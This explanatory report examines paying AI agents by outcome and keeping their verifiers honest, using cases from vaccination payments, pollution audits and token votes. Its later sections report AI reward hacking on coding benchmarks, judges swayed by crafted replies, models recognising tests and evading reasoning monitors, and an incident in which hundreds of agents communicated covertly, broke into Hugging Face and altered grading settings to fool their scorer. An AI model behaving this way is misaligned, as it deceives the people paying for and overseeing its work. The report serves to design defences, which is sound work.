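A payer who knows both error rates can correct the total by working backwards from the approval rate:

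p = (approval rate − b) / (1 − a − b)

An approval rate of 27% gives 0.17/0.85, or 20%, the true success rate in the example. To estimate the error rates, someone has to re-examine a sample of the verdicts using better evidence. The sample has to include rejected work, because counter-verification usually looks only at work the first verifier approved, so it would find the false passes but miss the false fails. Even then, the correction fixes only the total and doesn't get refunds to the shoppers who never received them.

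Checking approved work a second time can reduce false passes much further. With a 20% success rate, a second verifier with the same error rates would cut the share of payments for failed work from 30% to about 4%, but only if the two verifiers' mistakes were independent. Two language models reading the same confident message are likely to make the same mistake. A lookup in the payment system is a better second check, because the agent's wording doesn't affect whether the payment is there.

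## Inflated claims and easy cases

A verifier's mistakes may not be random, because a provider that earns a fee for every approval can look for them. It can also choose which jobs to take and how to report them, all without contacting the verifier. The crudest way to exploit the verifier's mistakes is to claim successes that never happened.

### Paying for each additional vaccinated child

In 2000, Gavi began offering governments $20 for each additional child they reported vaccinating against diphtheria, tetanus and pertussis. *Tracking progress towards universal childhood immunisation and the impact of global initiatives* (2008) compared the governments' counts with surveys. By 2006, the 51 countries receiving the payments had reported 13.9 million additional children, but the surveys indicated only 7.4 million. Gavi had paid $290 million when the survey figures would have justified $150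 million, so it paid about $39 for each additional child.

Some countries exaggerated far more than others. *Global childhood immunization coverage growing at only half the officially reported rate* (2008), a University of Washington press release about the study, reports that six countries overstated their increase by a factor of about four, ten by a factor of more than two, and 23 by less, while eight understated it.

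Official figures were often too high even before Gavi based payments on them. *Developing countries overstate vaccination coverage*, by Crabb, reports that World Health Organization researchers had found this in several developing countries for the years 1990 to 2000. The 2008 study therefore tested whether the gap between official and survey figures widened once a country joined the scheme, and found that it did, after allowing for lasting differences between countries and for changes over time. Stephen Lim, who co-wrote the study, said the team did not know exactly why, and suggested poor records or pressure on health workers to meet targets.

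Because Gavi paid for increases, a country that added the same 100,000 imaginary children to its total every year would have gained nothing. To profit, it would have had to exaggerate more each year. A payer who checks whether this year's figures look consistent with last year's can easily miss a growing exaggeration.

Paying on survey results would have removed the reward for false counts, but surveys are imprecise. The survey estimate was 7.4 million, but the true number could plausibly have been anywhere from 5.7 to 9.2 million, so the correct payment could have been anywhere from $115 million to $184 million. Gavi later ended the scheme. By 2014 its new rules required countries to pass checks on their data as well as meet performance goals, according to the Center for Vaccine Ethics and Policy's *Comment* (2014). A store that pays for refunds has an easier remedy because its payment system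 can count every refund rather than a sample.

False numbers can also come from the agent, which can mislead its provider much as schools have misled governments. In *The Political Economy of Bad Data*, Sandefur and Glassman (2015) found that African governments misreported vaccinations to donors, but that schools misreported enrolment to governments. According to a summary from the Center for Global Development, official enrolment exceeded survey estimates by 2.4 percentage points before countries abolished school fees, and the gap grew by roughly ten points afterwards. In Kenya and Rwanda, two of the worst cases, official and survey figures diverged when central grants for each pupil replaced fees.

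### Which claims prove false

If payment encourages false claims, they should be most common where the fee is highest. This can be tested in the circumcision programme in Zimbabwe, which paid Population Services International and its recruiters more for patients aged 15 to 29. Gorman, Arce and colleagues (2025), in *Factors associated with overreporting based on community verification results*, analysed interviews with 1,412 patients, 19% of whom did not plausibly confirm their record. After adjustment for other factors, the odds that a patient would not do so were 2.21 times as high among those aged 15 to 29 as among boys under 15. If 13% of the boys' records failed this check, about 25% of the older group's would fail.

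Patients in the age group that earned recruiters more were also harder to reach, with 2.92 times the odds of not being interviewed. Invented patients would explain both patterns, and the verifiers who traced patients suspected that staff had fabricated records. They said some patients signed up with a recruiter but never had the operation, and completing such a patient's form would have earned the recruiter more if the patient was aged 15 to 29. But stigma could also explain the results if older patients more often gave false details to avoid a follow-up visit.

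Verification seems to have made unconfirmed records less likely. In a district's second round of checks, the odds of an unconfirmed record were 0.39 times those in the first. The analysis included only sites that nobody had checked before, so the improvement may have come from staff who had heard about the first round or taken part in it elsewhere.

A payer could remove the temptation by paying the same fee for every patient, but recruiters would then have less reason to look for the men the programme most wanted. Checking the expensive claims more often would discourage inflated ones and still give recruiters a reason to look for those men. The same approach suits Fin's sales conversations, where accepting a potential customer earns ten times as much as turning one away.

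A wrong count is not always an attempt to earn more. *Factors associated with misreporting in performance-based financing in Burkina Faso* (Kuunibe, Lohmann and colleagues, 2019) found that facilities reported too few services as well as too many. The chance of misreporting was related to the number of clinical staff, the size of the local population and the distance to the district office, but the data weren't enough to explain why. Such patterns can help a payer decide where to check, but they don't justify accusing anyone.

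Closer observation found more deliberate falsification. *Unintended consequences of community verifications for performance-based financing in Burkina Faso* (Turcotte-Tremblay, Gali-Gali and colleagues, 2017) reported falsified records. Gorman and colleagues note that two of three such case studies in Burkina Faso found widespread fabrication by staff whose pay depended on results.

### Submitting until something passes

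A provider can profit from failed work without lying about it, by submitting it repeatedly. Suppose a verifier wrongly approves 10% of failed work, and each verdict is independent. The chance that it rejects the same failed job ten times in a row is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, so the provider has about a 65% chance of being paid within ten attempts.

| Submissions of failed work | Chance of payment at 10% false passes | At 2% |
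|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 2% |
| 2 | 19% | 4% |
| 3 | 27% | 6% |
| 5 | 41% | 10% |
| 10 | 65% | 18% |
| 20 | 88% | 33% |

If the fee is $20, each new submission earns the provider $2 on average at the 10% rate. Rewording a report costs a few cents, so the provider can expect to profit by continuing to resubmit.

How much an agent can gain by resubmitting work depends on the verifier. A program that runs fixed tests will usually give identical files the same verdict, so resubmitting them gains nothing. A language model's verdict can change with the wording, as Advani found. Real verifiers probably fall between judging each submission independently and always repeating the same verdict.

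The obvious remedy is to limit the number of attempts. ERC-8183 does this for each job, because a rejection closes the job and returns the payer's money. But a strict limit hurts honest providers. If the verifier wrongly rejects 5% of good work, allowing one submission leaves that 5% unpaid. Allowing two leaves only 0.25% unpaid, but raises the chance of payment for failed work from 10% to 19%.

A better rule is to allow a second submission but require two independent verifiers to approve it. Failed work then has a 10.9% chance of payment over both submissions, while good work has a 99.5% chance. The payer buys the extra verdict only for jobs rejected the first time. However, any limit on submissions also restricts real corrections, and the Center for AI Safety's experiment with a reviewing agent showed that revision can improve work.

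These limits count only official submissions. A provider with a model similar to the verifier's can produce ten versions, judge them privately and submit only the one most likely to pass.

### Splitting one job into several

Any fee per unit gives the provider a reason to make the units smaller. Fin charges at most one fee per conversation, so a shopper with two questions brings in $0.99 in one chat and $1.98 in two. An agent that gained from this could answer the first question and ask the shopper to open a new chat for the second.

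Suppose shoppers bring 1,000 problems in a month, and splitting turns them into 1,200 paid conversations. The store could remove the 200 extra fees by paying only one fee per shopper per week. But if shoppers who had already written that week bring another 50 new problems, the provider solves those for free and has to charge about 5% more to earn the same.

Splitting purchases can also help an agent avoid scrutiny. TessPay gives purchases under $10 a lighter check, so four $9 purchases could avoid the heavier check that a single $36 purchase would get. The remedy is to add up related purchases before applying the threshold, but somebody then has to define "related", and legitimate small purchases will sometimes have to wait for the heavier check.

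### Choosing the easy cases

A payer can overpay a provider that reports its results truthfully if the provider takes only easy jobs. Suppose half of a store's 100 cases are easy, with an 80% success rate, and half are hard, with a 20% success rate. Each attempt costs the provider $2. If it attempts all the cases, it spends $200, solves 50 and breaks even at $4 per success. If it attempts only the easy ones at that price, it spends $100 and receives $160. The store overpays for the easy cases and still has to deal with the hard ones.

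This is harmless if the payer expects it. A store may want an agent to do the routine work cheaply and leave the rest to its staff. The store should then pay a price based on easy cases, $2.50 per success in this example.

Evidence on "cherry picking" in aid, the selection of people who are easy to reach, is limited, though warnings about it are common. Dijkstra found that the quantitative studies usually did not check for it or for gaming. But programmes that took no steps to reach their intended groups often distributed their benefits less fairly because of cherry picking.

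One way to select cases is to exclude failures afterwards. Under the United Kingdom's Quality and Outcomes Framework, introduced in 2004, part of a family doctor's income depends on the share of eligible patients who meet targets such as a healthy blood pressure. Doctors may exclude patients for whom a target is unsuitable, or who ignore repeated invitations. This option removes a reason to press treatment on people it might harm, but doctors could also use it to drop anyone who missed a target.

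The evidence that these exclusions reflect gaming is weak, though critics often treat them as proof of it. *Exclusion of Patients from Pay-for-Performance Targets by English Physicians* (Doran, Fullwood and colleagues, 2008) examined 8,105 practices and found little sign of widespread gaming. The median practice excluded 5.3% of patients, and exclusions accounted for about 1.5% of the scheme's cost. However, totals like these can't show whether each exclusion was justified.

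A few exclusions can decide whether a provider near a payment threshold gets paid. Deloitte's invented refund contract pays $12,000 once the monthly resolution rate reaches 60%, so an agent that resolves 590 of 1,000 eligible requests earns nothing. If the provider can have 17 of the 410 failures declared ineligible, the rate becomes 590 out of 983, just over 60%, and the store owes the full $12,000. Agreeing on exclusions before the work starts prevents this, but the provider then bears the cost of cases that turn out to be impossible only after the agent has tried them.

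### Case-mix prices and random assignment

Case-mix pricing means paying more for cases that are harder to solve. In the example with 100 cases, the store would pay $2.50 for an easy success and $10 for a hard one, so the provider would break even on both. Somebody has to classify the cases, though, and the provider would gain $7.50 each time an easy success was labelled hard. The store should therefore base the classes on facts it can check before the agent begins, such as the age of an order or the number of items in it. These facts will predict difficulty only roughly, so some easy cases will remain in the higher-priced class.

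Random assignment stops a provider from picking its cases. The payer assigns each case by lottery and counts it in the provider's results, even if the provider hands it back. This also makes comparisons between providers fairer, because their cases differ only by chance. But a job will sometimes go to an agent that is bad at it when a specialist was available.

Neither remedy ensures that the provider tries hard. The UK's Work Programme, which began in 2011, paid contractors mainly for getting long-term unemployed people into lasting jobs. It assigned clients at random to the contractors in each area, and offered up to about £13,700 for a client in the hardest group, compared with about £3,800 in the easiest. Contractors could not refuse anyone, but they could concentrate on the clients most likely to find work, and they had reason to, because even the higher fee was worth little if they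 expected to fail. In *The Work Programme* (2014), the National Audit Office reported that contractors planned to spend 54% less on each harder-to-help client than they had promised in their bids.

An agent provider can neglect cases in the same way by using a cheap model for the jobs it expects to lose. A contract can require a minimum effort on every case, such as a set computing budget, but the payer is then paying for effort again, which removes some of the appeal of paying only for success.

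### Work that fits the test and nothing else

Agents can also pass the verifier's test without doing the job it is supposed to measure, which AI researchers call reward hacking. The best recent measurements of this come from programming, where automated tests determine whether an agent has passed.

*Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, a Scale AI paper by Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026), examines 3,810 attempts that had passed such tests. The researchers counted an exploit only if the record showed how the agent had bypassed the task, that the agent had done so knowingly, and that the bypass affected or was meant to affect the score. In the most common type of exploit, the agent found the existing solution in a project's stored history. The largest changes were on SWE-Bench Pro, a set of tasks from real software projects.

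| Model | Passed tasks compared | Share with a confirmed exploit |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 49 | 24% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 49 | 73% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 36 | 11% |
| GPT-5.1 | 104 | 2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 104 | 68% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96 | 0% |

A task counts as exploited if any passing attempt at it used an exploit. The agents did not all have the same access to project histories and the internet, so part of the difference may come from some having more opportunity to cheat. The models are also compared on different tasks, because a model that stops cheating may fail a task, which then drops out of its results. But Fable 5 had exploited 67% of the 36 tasks that Fable 5.1 passed, so most of the fall remains when the tasks are the same.

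Fable 5 passed 13 tasks that Fable 5.1 did not, but it had used an exploit on 12 of them. Under outcome payment, each of those 12 would have earned a fee. A provider that chose its model by the number of approved jobs would have preferred the model that cheated more.

A payer might accept a copied fix, since the bug would be gone, but most paid jobs have no existing answer to copy. The habit of looking for another way to pass when the work gets hard still carries over to those jobs. In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) gave models 20 difficult programming tasks after removing the answers and blocking the internet. Nearly every model still searched for the answer, usually after an honest attempt had stalled, and the searches clustered on the hardest tasks. If case-mix pricing or random assignment leads a provider to take on harder jobs, its agent may try more shortcuts on them, so those jobs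 need closer checks.

Cheating rates vary so much between tests that a single overall figure would mean little. In METR's 2025 tests, which Luo and colleagues cite, OpenAI's o3 used exploits in 30.4% of attempts on one set of tasks and 0.7% on another. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) found rates from zero for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model trained heavily by reinforcement learning. DeepSeek-V3, a related model without that training, had a rate of 0.6%. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of such tests, calls the comparison between the two DeepSeek models suggestive and warns against pooling different kinds of exploit into one rate.

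### Repairing the test

Payers can reduce exploits by repairing the test. In *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) built a system that looks for flaws in tests of AI agents and found 219. It could get nearly perfect scores on most of the tests without solving any tasks. When the system also repaired the flaws and searched again, the share of exploitable tasks on four tests fell from nearly 100% to under 10%. Two of those tests had no known exploits left within three rounds.

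Blocking a known exploit once is often not enough. In three repairs, Luo and colleagues found that the same protected information could still be reached by another route. They therefore replayed the old exploit, let agents attempt the repaired task again and examined every new pass. No attempt against the final versions reached the protected information, and all the new passes were legitimate. The new attempts also checked that honest work could still pass. If the team had counted only exploits, a repair that blocked every solution would have looked like a complete success.

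All of this takes repeated runs and careful reading, which makes sense for a test used to decide thousands of payments but is hard to justify for a single $200 job.

Another remedy is for the payer to publish the standard and some examples but keep a fresh sample of cases hidden until the final check. METR's two rates for o3 may differ partly because agents could see the scoring method on the first set of tasks, though the tasks differed in other ways too. Hiding cases would also make it harder for honest providers to prepare or to contest a rejection, because they would know less about what the verifier will examine.

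### What training on scores teaches

In November 2026, Paul Christiano, who helped invent the method of training AI models on people's ratings of their answers, gave three lectures in Toronto about losing control of AI. Part of the argument applies directly to outcome payment. Field (2026) reports in *'Sock puppets'* that Christiano and Geoffrey Hinton, who hosted the lectures, argued that training on ratings gives a model a reason to get a high score, which is different from teaching it to help. As models become more capable, they learn to game the grading. Gibbs (2026) reports in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* that Christiano also said models can recognise a test and already adjust to what the evaluator seems to want.

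*Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning* (Baum, 2026) describes an agent that earns a reward for completing its task and receives a penalty if an imperfect monitor catches it breaking a rule. Suppose breaking the rule raises its chance of success from 20% to 90%, and the monitor catches one violation in ten. The violation gains the agent 0.7 of a reward on average, so the penalty must be more than seven times the reward to outweigh this gain. If further training teaches the agent to hide better, so that the monitor catches only one violation in twenty, the penalty must be more than fourteen times the reward. More training can therefore make the agent less safe. A better monitor helps, but in Baum's view it leads to a contest in which even one loss may be unacceptable for the developer.

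The best reply is that exploit rates have fallen. GPT-6 Astra's rate was zero, down from 68% for its predecessor, which should not have happened if training on scores always made cheating worse. Christiano accepts part of this. In the interview *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he expects repaired tests and better graders to help for the next few generations of models, but gives no single current approach better than even odds of keeping a superintelligence under control. Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, disagrees with Christiano mainly about speed. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Erdil puts the chance that AI will rapidly accelerate its own development within three years at 10% to 20%. His estimate is a reason to worry less about a sudden takeover, but it does not answer the argument about rewards.

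Better graders work for now, according to both Christiano and the newer measurements, which is somewhat reassuring for a payer signing a one-year contract. But Luo and colleagues could count only exploits that left evidence in the record, so exploit rates may have fallen because agents learned to hide their shortcuts. To guard against this, a payer can keep one check that the provider never uses in training, and make it look like ordinary work. However, because the provider can't learn from that check, its agent will improve more slowly at whatever the check measures.

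## Keeping the verifier independent

A hidden check helps a payer only if the verifier who runs it reports the result accurately. When payment depends on the verdict, both the payer and the provider can gain by changing it, and influencing the verifier may cost the provider less than doing the work.

### How much a false verdict is worth

*Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (Tirole, 1986) studies a supervisor who can hide evidence in return for a secret payment. The supervisor stays honest only if honesty is worth more than the largest bribe anyone would pay. Under outcome payment, the verifier must therefore have more to lose from a false pass than the provider has to gain.

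Suppose an agent botches a $200 translation job. Its provider has already spent money on the attempt, so a false pass is worth the full $200 to the provider. The payer rechecks one verdict in five and always recognises a false pass when it rechecks one. It then drops the verifier, which loses $1,500 in future profit. One false pass therefore costs the verifier $300 on average, which is more than the provider would offer for it, but the provider may want to buy several.

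| False passes sold | Most the provider would pay | Verifier's expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $200 | $300 |
| 3 | $600 | $732 |
| 5 | $1,000 | $1,008 |
| 6 | $1,200 | $1,107 |
| 20 | $4,000 | $1,483 |

Once a deal covers six or more false passes, both the verifier and the provider can profit from it, because the verifier can lose the account only once while the provider gains from every job. This is a bigger problem with agents than with clinics because agents work faster. The payer could instead charge the verifier for each false pass it finds. If the payer re-examines one verdict in five, the charge has to exceed $1,000, five times the fee. A charge that large works however many verdicts the provider tries to buy. A small verifier may not have that much money, so the payer would need a deposit in advance.

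A provider that chooses its own verifier often doesn't need to bribe it. The provider can hire a lenient one and keep hiring it, without the two discussing the arrangement.

The payer has a similar temptation, because a false fail saves it $200 if it can keep the translations after a rejection. The verifier can profit from false fails too. If the payer offers a $250 reward for each reported failure, the reward outbids any bribe for hiding one, but the verifier could also earn it by rejecting good work, or demand money from an honest provider for not doing so. Neither abuse is possible in Tirole's model, because the supervisor there can hide evidence but not invent it.

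Khalil, Lawarrée and Yun (2006) modelled a supervisor who can both take bribes and extort. The best contract in their model may tolerate some bribery but never extortion, because a provider whose work failed at least has to pay the bribe, whereas extortion punishes a provider whose work succeeded. They conclude that fighting corruption should start with evidence that is hard to distort. A payment record is such evidence for a refund, but nothing comparable exists for the quality of a translation.

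### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

The strongest direct evidence on who should choose and pay a verifier comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, plants with high pollution potential have had to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. No audit firm could serve a plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could decertify inaccurate auditors. Yet plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) on average, when a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000. Some auditors were evidently skipping some measurements.

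Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement together with the state's regulator. Their experiment covered 473 plants around two cities over two years. About half of the plants, chosen at random, came under new rules:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, whatever the audit found.
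- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the repeat readings. The more accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end, the colleges took repeat readings at a sample of plants under the old rules, so the researchers could compare auditors' honesty under the old and new rules. Under the old rules, auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particles in the air, while the repeat readings showed that 59% did. Auditors reported 73% of plants as just below the limit, in the top quarter of the permitted range, where a false figure attracts little attention. Only 19% of the repeat readings fell in that quarter.

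Across all the pollutants, 29% of the auditors' readings under the old rules falsely showed compliance. The new rules cut such false reports by about 80%, but auditors still placed 39% of plants just below the limit for particles, compared with 14% in the repeat readings.

Some auditing firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time, and the same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a compliant reading where the new rules applied. This means better auditors do not explain the change.

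The plants under the new rules also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audit visits (a standard deviation measures how widely readings are spread). A few very dirty plants under the old rules account for part of this gap, and limiting the influence of extreme readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14. The improvement came mainly from water pollution at the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limit barely changed. Duflo and colleagues connect this with how the regulator treated violations. The regulator threatened to close plants or cut off their power in fewer than 10% of cases where they exceeded a limit by less than half, but in more than 70% where they exceeded it tenfold. Honest verdicts seem to have changed behaviour mostly where the plant was likely to face a severe penalty. An outcome contract withholds the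 fee for any failure, so it might affect ordinary failures more.

The experiment tested the new rules as a package, so it can't show how much each one contributed. Two comparisons offer clues, though neither was randomised. The pollution that auditors reported under the new rules fell during the first year, then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations just as the accuracy pay began. And after a repeat visit to one of their clients, auditors reported more accurately at plants under the old rules, where they had not expected any checks.

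The blogger gulzar05 (2015) objected that it didn't take a long and expensive experiment to learn that auditors a factory picks and pays are worse than independent ones. Some Indian states already used randomly assigned, independent audits for small public works such as school buildings. It is fair to say the result was unsurprising, but it is still useful here. Zendesk's arrangement is weaker than Gujarat's old one because Zendesk runs the verifier itself instead of hiring an outside firm.

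In 2015 the regulator issued guidelines that require random assignment, according to *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, an account by J-PAL, the research network behind the study. The revised scheme cited the experiment, according to 3ie, which helped fund the study. Duflo and colleagues measured results for only two years, so the study doesn't show whether the gains lasted longer. They also warned that the people who repeat the readings could eventually start colluding with the auditors.

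### What each verifier stands to gain

The verifiers now available for agents' work have different reasons to get a verdict wrong.

| Verifier | Gain from a false pass | Gain from a false fail |
|---|---|---|
| The seller's own model | The seller collects a fee it has not earned | None; the seller loses a fee |
| The payer | None | The payer keeps the fee, and perhaps the work |
| A third party that the provider chose | More business from the provider | None |
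| A third party that the payer chose | None | More business from the payer |
| Holders of a digital token | A bribe or a winning bet, or a reward for voting with the majority | The same |

A seller can profit from its own model's mistakes without anyone planning it. Suppose it charges $1.50 per resolution and its model reviews 100,000 conversations a month. If an update makes the model approve two more conversations in every hundred, the seller earns another $3,000 a month. Its staff have a reason to look for resolved conversations that went unbilled, because each one loses the company money, but they learn of a wrongly approved conversation only if a customer finds it and complains. Over time, the corrections will tend to favour the seller. There is no evidence that Zendesk has loosened its standard. A seller that overcharged noticeably would lose customers, but customers can't easily see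 the error rate.

ERC-8183 lets the payer act as evaluator. This is risky for providers because the payer has the least reason to report successes it must pay for, even though it has the most reason to catch false passes. A payer who needs the provider again will probably be fair. Inside a large company, the person who checks the work may even be too generous, since a manager who persuaded the company to buy an agent will want it to look successful.

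Hiring an outside firm doesn't solve the problem if one side does the hiring. Duflo and colleagues cite Strobl and Xia (2011), who compared credit ratings of the same companies from two agencies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the company-paid agency probably had more business at stake.

A third-party verifier also needs access to the evidence, and often only the provider can supply it. In Zimbabwe, verifiers relied on local recruiters to find patients, and some recruiters led them to the wrong person. A verifier that sees only the logs a provider chooses to send can be misled in a similar way.

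### A disputed vote

Some blockchain services settle disputes by a vote among holders of a particular digital token. Polymarket, a site for betting on real events, uses such a system, called UMA. Anyone can propose the result of a bet by depositing $750, and if somebody disputes the proposal, holders of UMA's token vote on it.

In March 2025, this system settled a bet on whether Ukraine would agree to a minerals deal with Donald Trump before April. Trading in the bet had exceeded $7 million. According to Cryptonewz (2025), the odds of "yes" rose from 9% to 100% between 24 and 25 March, and the bet paid out as "yes" although the two countries had announced no agreement. Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Polymarket suffers governance attack as whale manipulates Ukraine bet resolution; refuses refunds* attributes the result to manipulation by a large token holder who cast a substantial number of the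 "yes" votes. Polymarket acknowledged that the result contradicted its users' expectations, but gave no refunds.

*Polymarket faces scrutiny over $7M Ukraine mineral deal bet* quotes a pseudonymous user, Tenadome, who disputed that the vote was rigged. Tenadome argued that the deciding voters take part in every dispute, mostly have ties to the UMA team and do not bet on Polymarket. In Tenadome's view, they ignored a clarification of the bet's terms to collect their voting rewards and avoid a penalty.

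Tenadome's version is in some ways worse for anyone who wants to verify work this way. A payer could try to exclude voters who have money on the result, but UMA rewards those who vote with the majority and penalises those who don't. Even a voter with no other interest therefore has to predict how the rest will vote, and has a reason to follow the facts only if the others are likely to do so.

Bloomberg Law's *Millions on Polymarket Decided by Anonymous Crypto Holders* (2025) described a growing backlash from users in August. In December, Bloomberg Law's *Polymarket Is Struggling With a $59 Million Bet About Itself* (2025) reported that another vote would decide whether Polymarket had launched its US site, which it had opened to a small group of testers. An independent verifier would not have prevented that dispute, because the traders disagreed about what "live" meant.

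Few people would try to swing a token vote over a single $200 translation, but a provider with thousands of similar jobs awaiting verdicts might, especially if one ruling sets the pattern for the rest.

### Verifiers that can be swayed for free

In Tirole's model, someone has to pay for a false verdict. Swaying a language model may require no payment, because the work it is judging can influence it. Advani changed up to a quarter of verdicts by altering only the tone of failure messages. Deliberate attempts to sway the judge can have a much larger effect. In *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024) tested a program that answered every request with the same irrelevant reply, which they had designed to sway the judge. On one popular test, the judge preferred this reply to a real model's answers 86.5% of the time, after an adjustment for length.

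Models can also favour their own work. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) compared models' preferences with people's. GPT-4 gave its own answers a win rate about 10% higher than people did, and Claude v1 about 25% higher, while GPT-3.5 showed no such preference. Zheng and colleagues considered the data too limited to settle whether this was real favouritism. *Play Favorites* (Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues, 2025) used more data, with over 5,000 answers that human experts had also rated. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored their own answers too highly, as well as those of other models from their own companies.

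These models are all old, and much of the evidence comes from comparing chat answers rather than deciding whether a paid job succeeded, so the percentages can't be used directly in a billing calculation. But even a small bias would matter. If an agent succeeds at 20% of its tasks and the verifier wrongly rejects 5% of successes, a rise in the false-pass rate from 10% to 15% increases the share of payments going to failed work from 30% to 39%.

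### When agents study how they are scored

An agent may also target the verifier without prompting from its provider. In July 2026, agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while OpenAI was testing their hacking skills. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from each other communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Many had tasks that were impossible because of mistakes in the test, so they looked for a general way to fool the program that scored them. They seem to have broken in mainly to learn how that program worked, rather than to steal the answers.

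Within hours of setting up the board, the agents could produce answers that the scorer would accept. But they expected the scorer to check how they had obtained those answers and to disqualify any agent that had cheated. As METR understands it, OpenAI had not included this check. Expecting one discouraged the agents from cheating the easy way, but it also led hundreds of them to work on deceiving or altering the checker.

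METR also found false entries, all on a small scale, in about 7% of the agents' own records that it evaluated. In a later breach that METR did not investigate, five agents changed evaluation settings on OpenAI's research computers and retrieved private grading code, according to an OpenAI account that Mowshowitz quotes in *AI #195* (2026).

Nobody was paying for this work by the outcome. The incident shows that agents can put pressure on a verifier when only a score is at stake. A contract can fine the provider, which can then contain its agents better or train them differently, but the fine does not deter an agent directly.

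It doesn't show how often agents would behave like this in ordinary paid work. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, some running an unusually persistent internal model, and asked them to break into software. An agent that handles refunds usually has a job it can finish and no reason to attack anything. But paid jobs can also be impossible, and a provider paid only for success earns nothing when its agent admits that. A small fee for a well-supported report that a job cannot be done would give the provider a reason to let its agent stop.

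More recently, in the system card for GPT-6.2 Astra (its published account of the model's safety tests), OpenAI reported more signs than before that the model knew it was being evaluated. Mowshowitz notes that in some tests the model was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

An agent's ability to recognise tests matters less if a verifier checks every job, because an agent that behaves well whenever it expects a check will then behave well all the time. The danger is greater when a payer tries out an agent before signing a contract, or checks only some of its work. As an invented example, suppose an agent fails 5% of the jobs it recognises as tests and 20% of the others. A payer who relied on recognisable tests would expect 50 failures in 1,000 jobs and get close to 200. OpenAI's finding is not evidence that GPT-6.2 Astra does worse on paid jobs. A payer can avoid the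 problem cheaply by choosing which jobs to check after the agent has submitted them.

### Who should choose and pay the verifier

The safeguard with the best evidence is to let neither party choose the verifier, although the Gujarat experiment tested this only together with other changes. If one verifier in ten is lenient, a provider that chooses its own verifier can send all its work to the lenient one. Under random assignment, that verifier would get about a tenth of the work.

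Someone still has to run the random assignment of verifiers. A marketplace that earns a commission on every approved job would gain from filling the pool with lenient verifiers, so its commission should be the same whether the work passes or fails. Random assignment also needs enough qualified verifiers. For specialised work, such as checking a legal contract in Finnish, there may be only two or three, and the provider will probably know them all.

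The verifier's pay should not depend on the verdict, and it has to cover the cost of a real check. If properly checking a translation costs $15 and the verifier earns $8, it will skim the text or skip the check. Gujarat's old audit market met neither condition. Duflo and colleagues doubt that higher pay alone would have helped, because auditors could have kept the extra money without changing their reports.

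Paying verifiers for accuracy gives them a reason to check carefully, and the jump in Gujarat's second year suggests that it works. Gujarat's auditors had to match a fresh measurement of the same chimney or drain, whereas UMA rewards voters for matching each other. A payer who wants to reward accurate verdicts should therefore compare them with better evidence, such as a payment record or an expert's detailed review, rather than with the average opinion of other verifiers.

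Even a verifier that takes no fee can depend on the company it examines. METR accepted no payment for its investigation, but it used roughly $400,000 worth of free access to AI models. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the text. METR stands by its conclusions, but disclosed that a worry about discouraging companies from inviting outside investigators in future had influenced some drafting and editing decisions. A contract can reduce this dependence by giving the verifier a right to the evidence, so that it doesn't need the provider's goodwill.

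### Keeping models and systems apart

Using a judge from a different company than the agent's model should reduce favouritism, but it does less to prevent shared mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that on one set of test results, two models that both answered a question wrongly gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. On a question with four options, models choosing wrong answers at random would agree only a third of the time. Larger and more accurate models made especially similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies.

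This limits how much a second model can help. At a 20% success rate, a second model that approves half of the first one's false passes reduces the share of payments that go to failed work from 30% to about 18%. If the two models' errors were independent, the share would fall to 4%.

The verifier's computers, passwords and test cases should also be out of the agent's reach. Most of the evidence for this comes from cases without such separation. OpenAI intended to isolate its agents, but they still found a way to communicate, so a provider's assurance that its systems are separate is not enough. Where the outcome leaves a record in the payer's own system, the verifier can read it directly, using an account that neither the agent nor the provider can use. The payer should make sure that the agent has no permission to edit that record. For example, an agent that issues refunds needs permission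 to create payments but not to change the history of past ones.

### Checking the verifier

All of these arrangements work better if someone occasionally repeats the verifier's work. In Gujarat, false reports by pollution auditors fell sharply under new rules that included repeat readings for 20% of visits. Reported pollution was higher from the start of the rules, before the contract explicitly penalized inaccuracy, possibly because auditors expected the regulator to eventually drop the worst of them. In Côte d'Ivoire, years of repeat checks brought no steady improvement, partly because a second check does little to fix lost paperwork.

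Three features of the second checks in Gujarat would also work well for checking agents. The second checkers came from engineering colleges that did not compete for the same plants, so they had no reason to hurt a rival or protect a client. They arrived unannounced, and they measured the same thing in the same place soon after the first check, before conditions had changed much. Timing hardly matters when checking a refund, because the record doesn't change. If the agent's work is on a web page or in a database that changes every hour, the verifier should save a copy when it gives its verdict, or the second checker may be judging something different.

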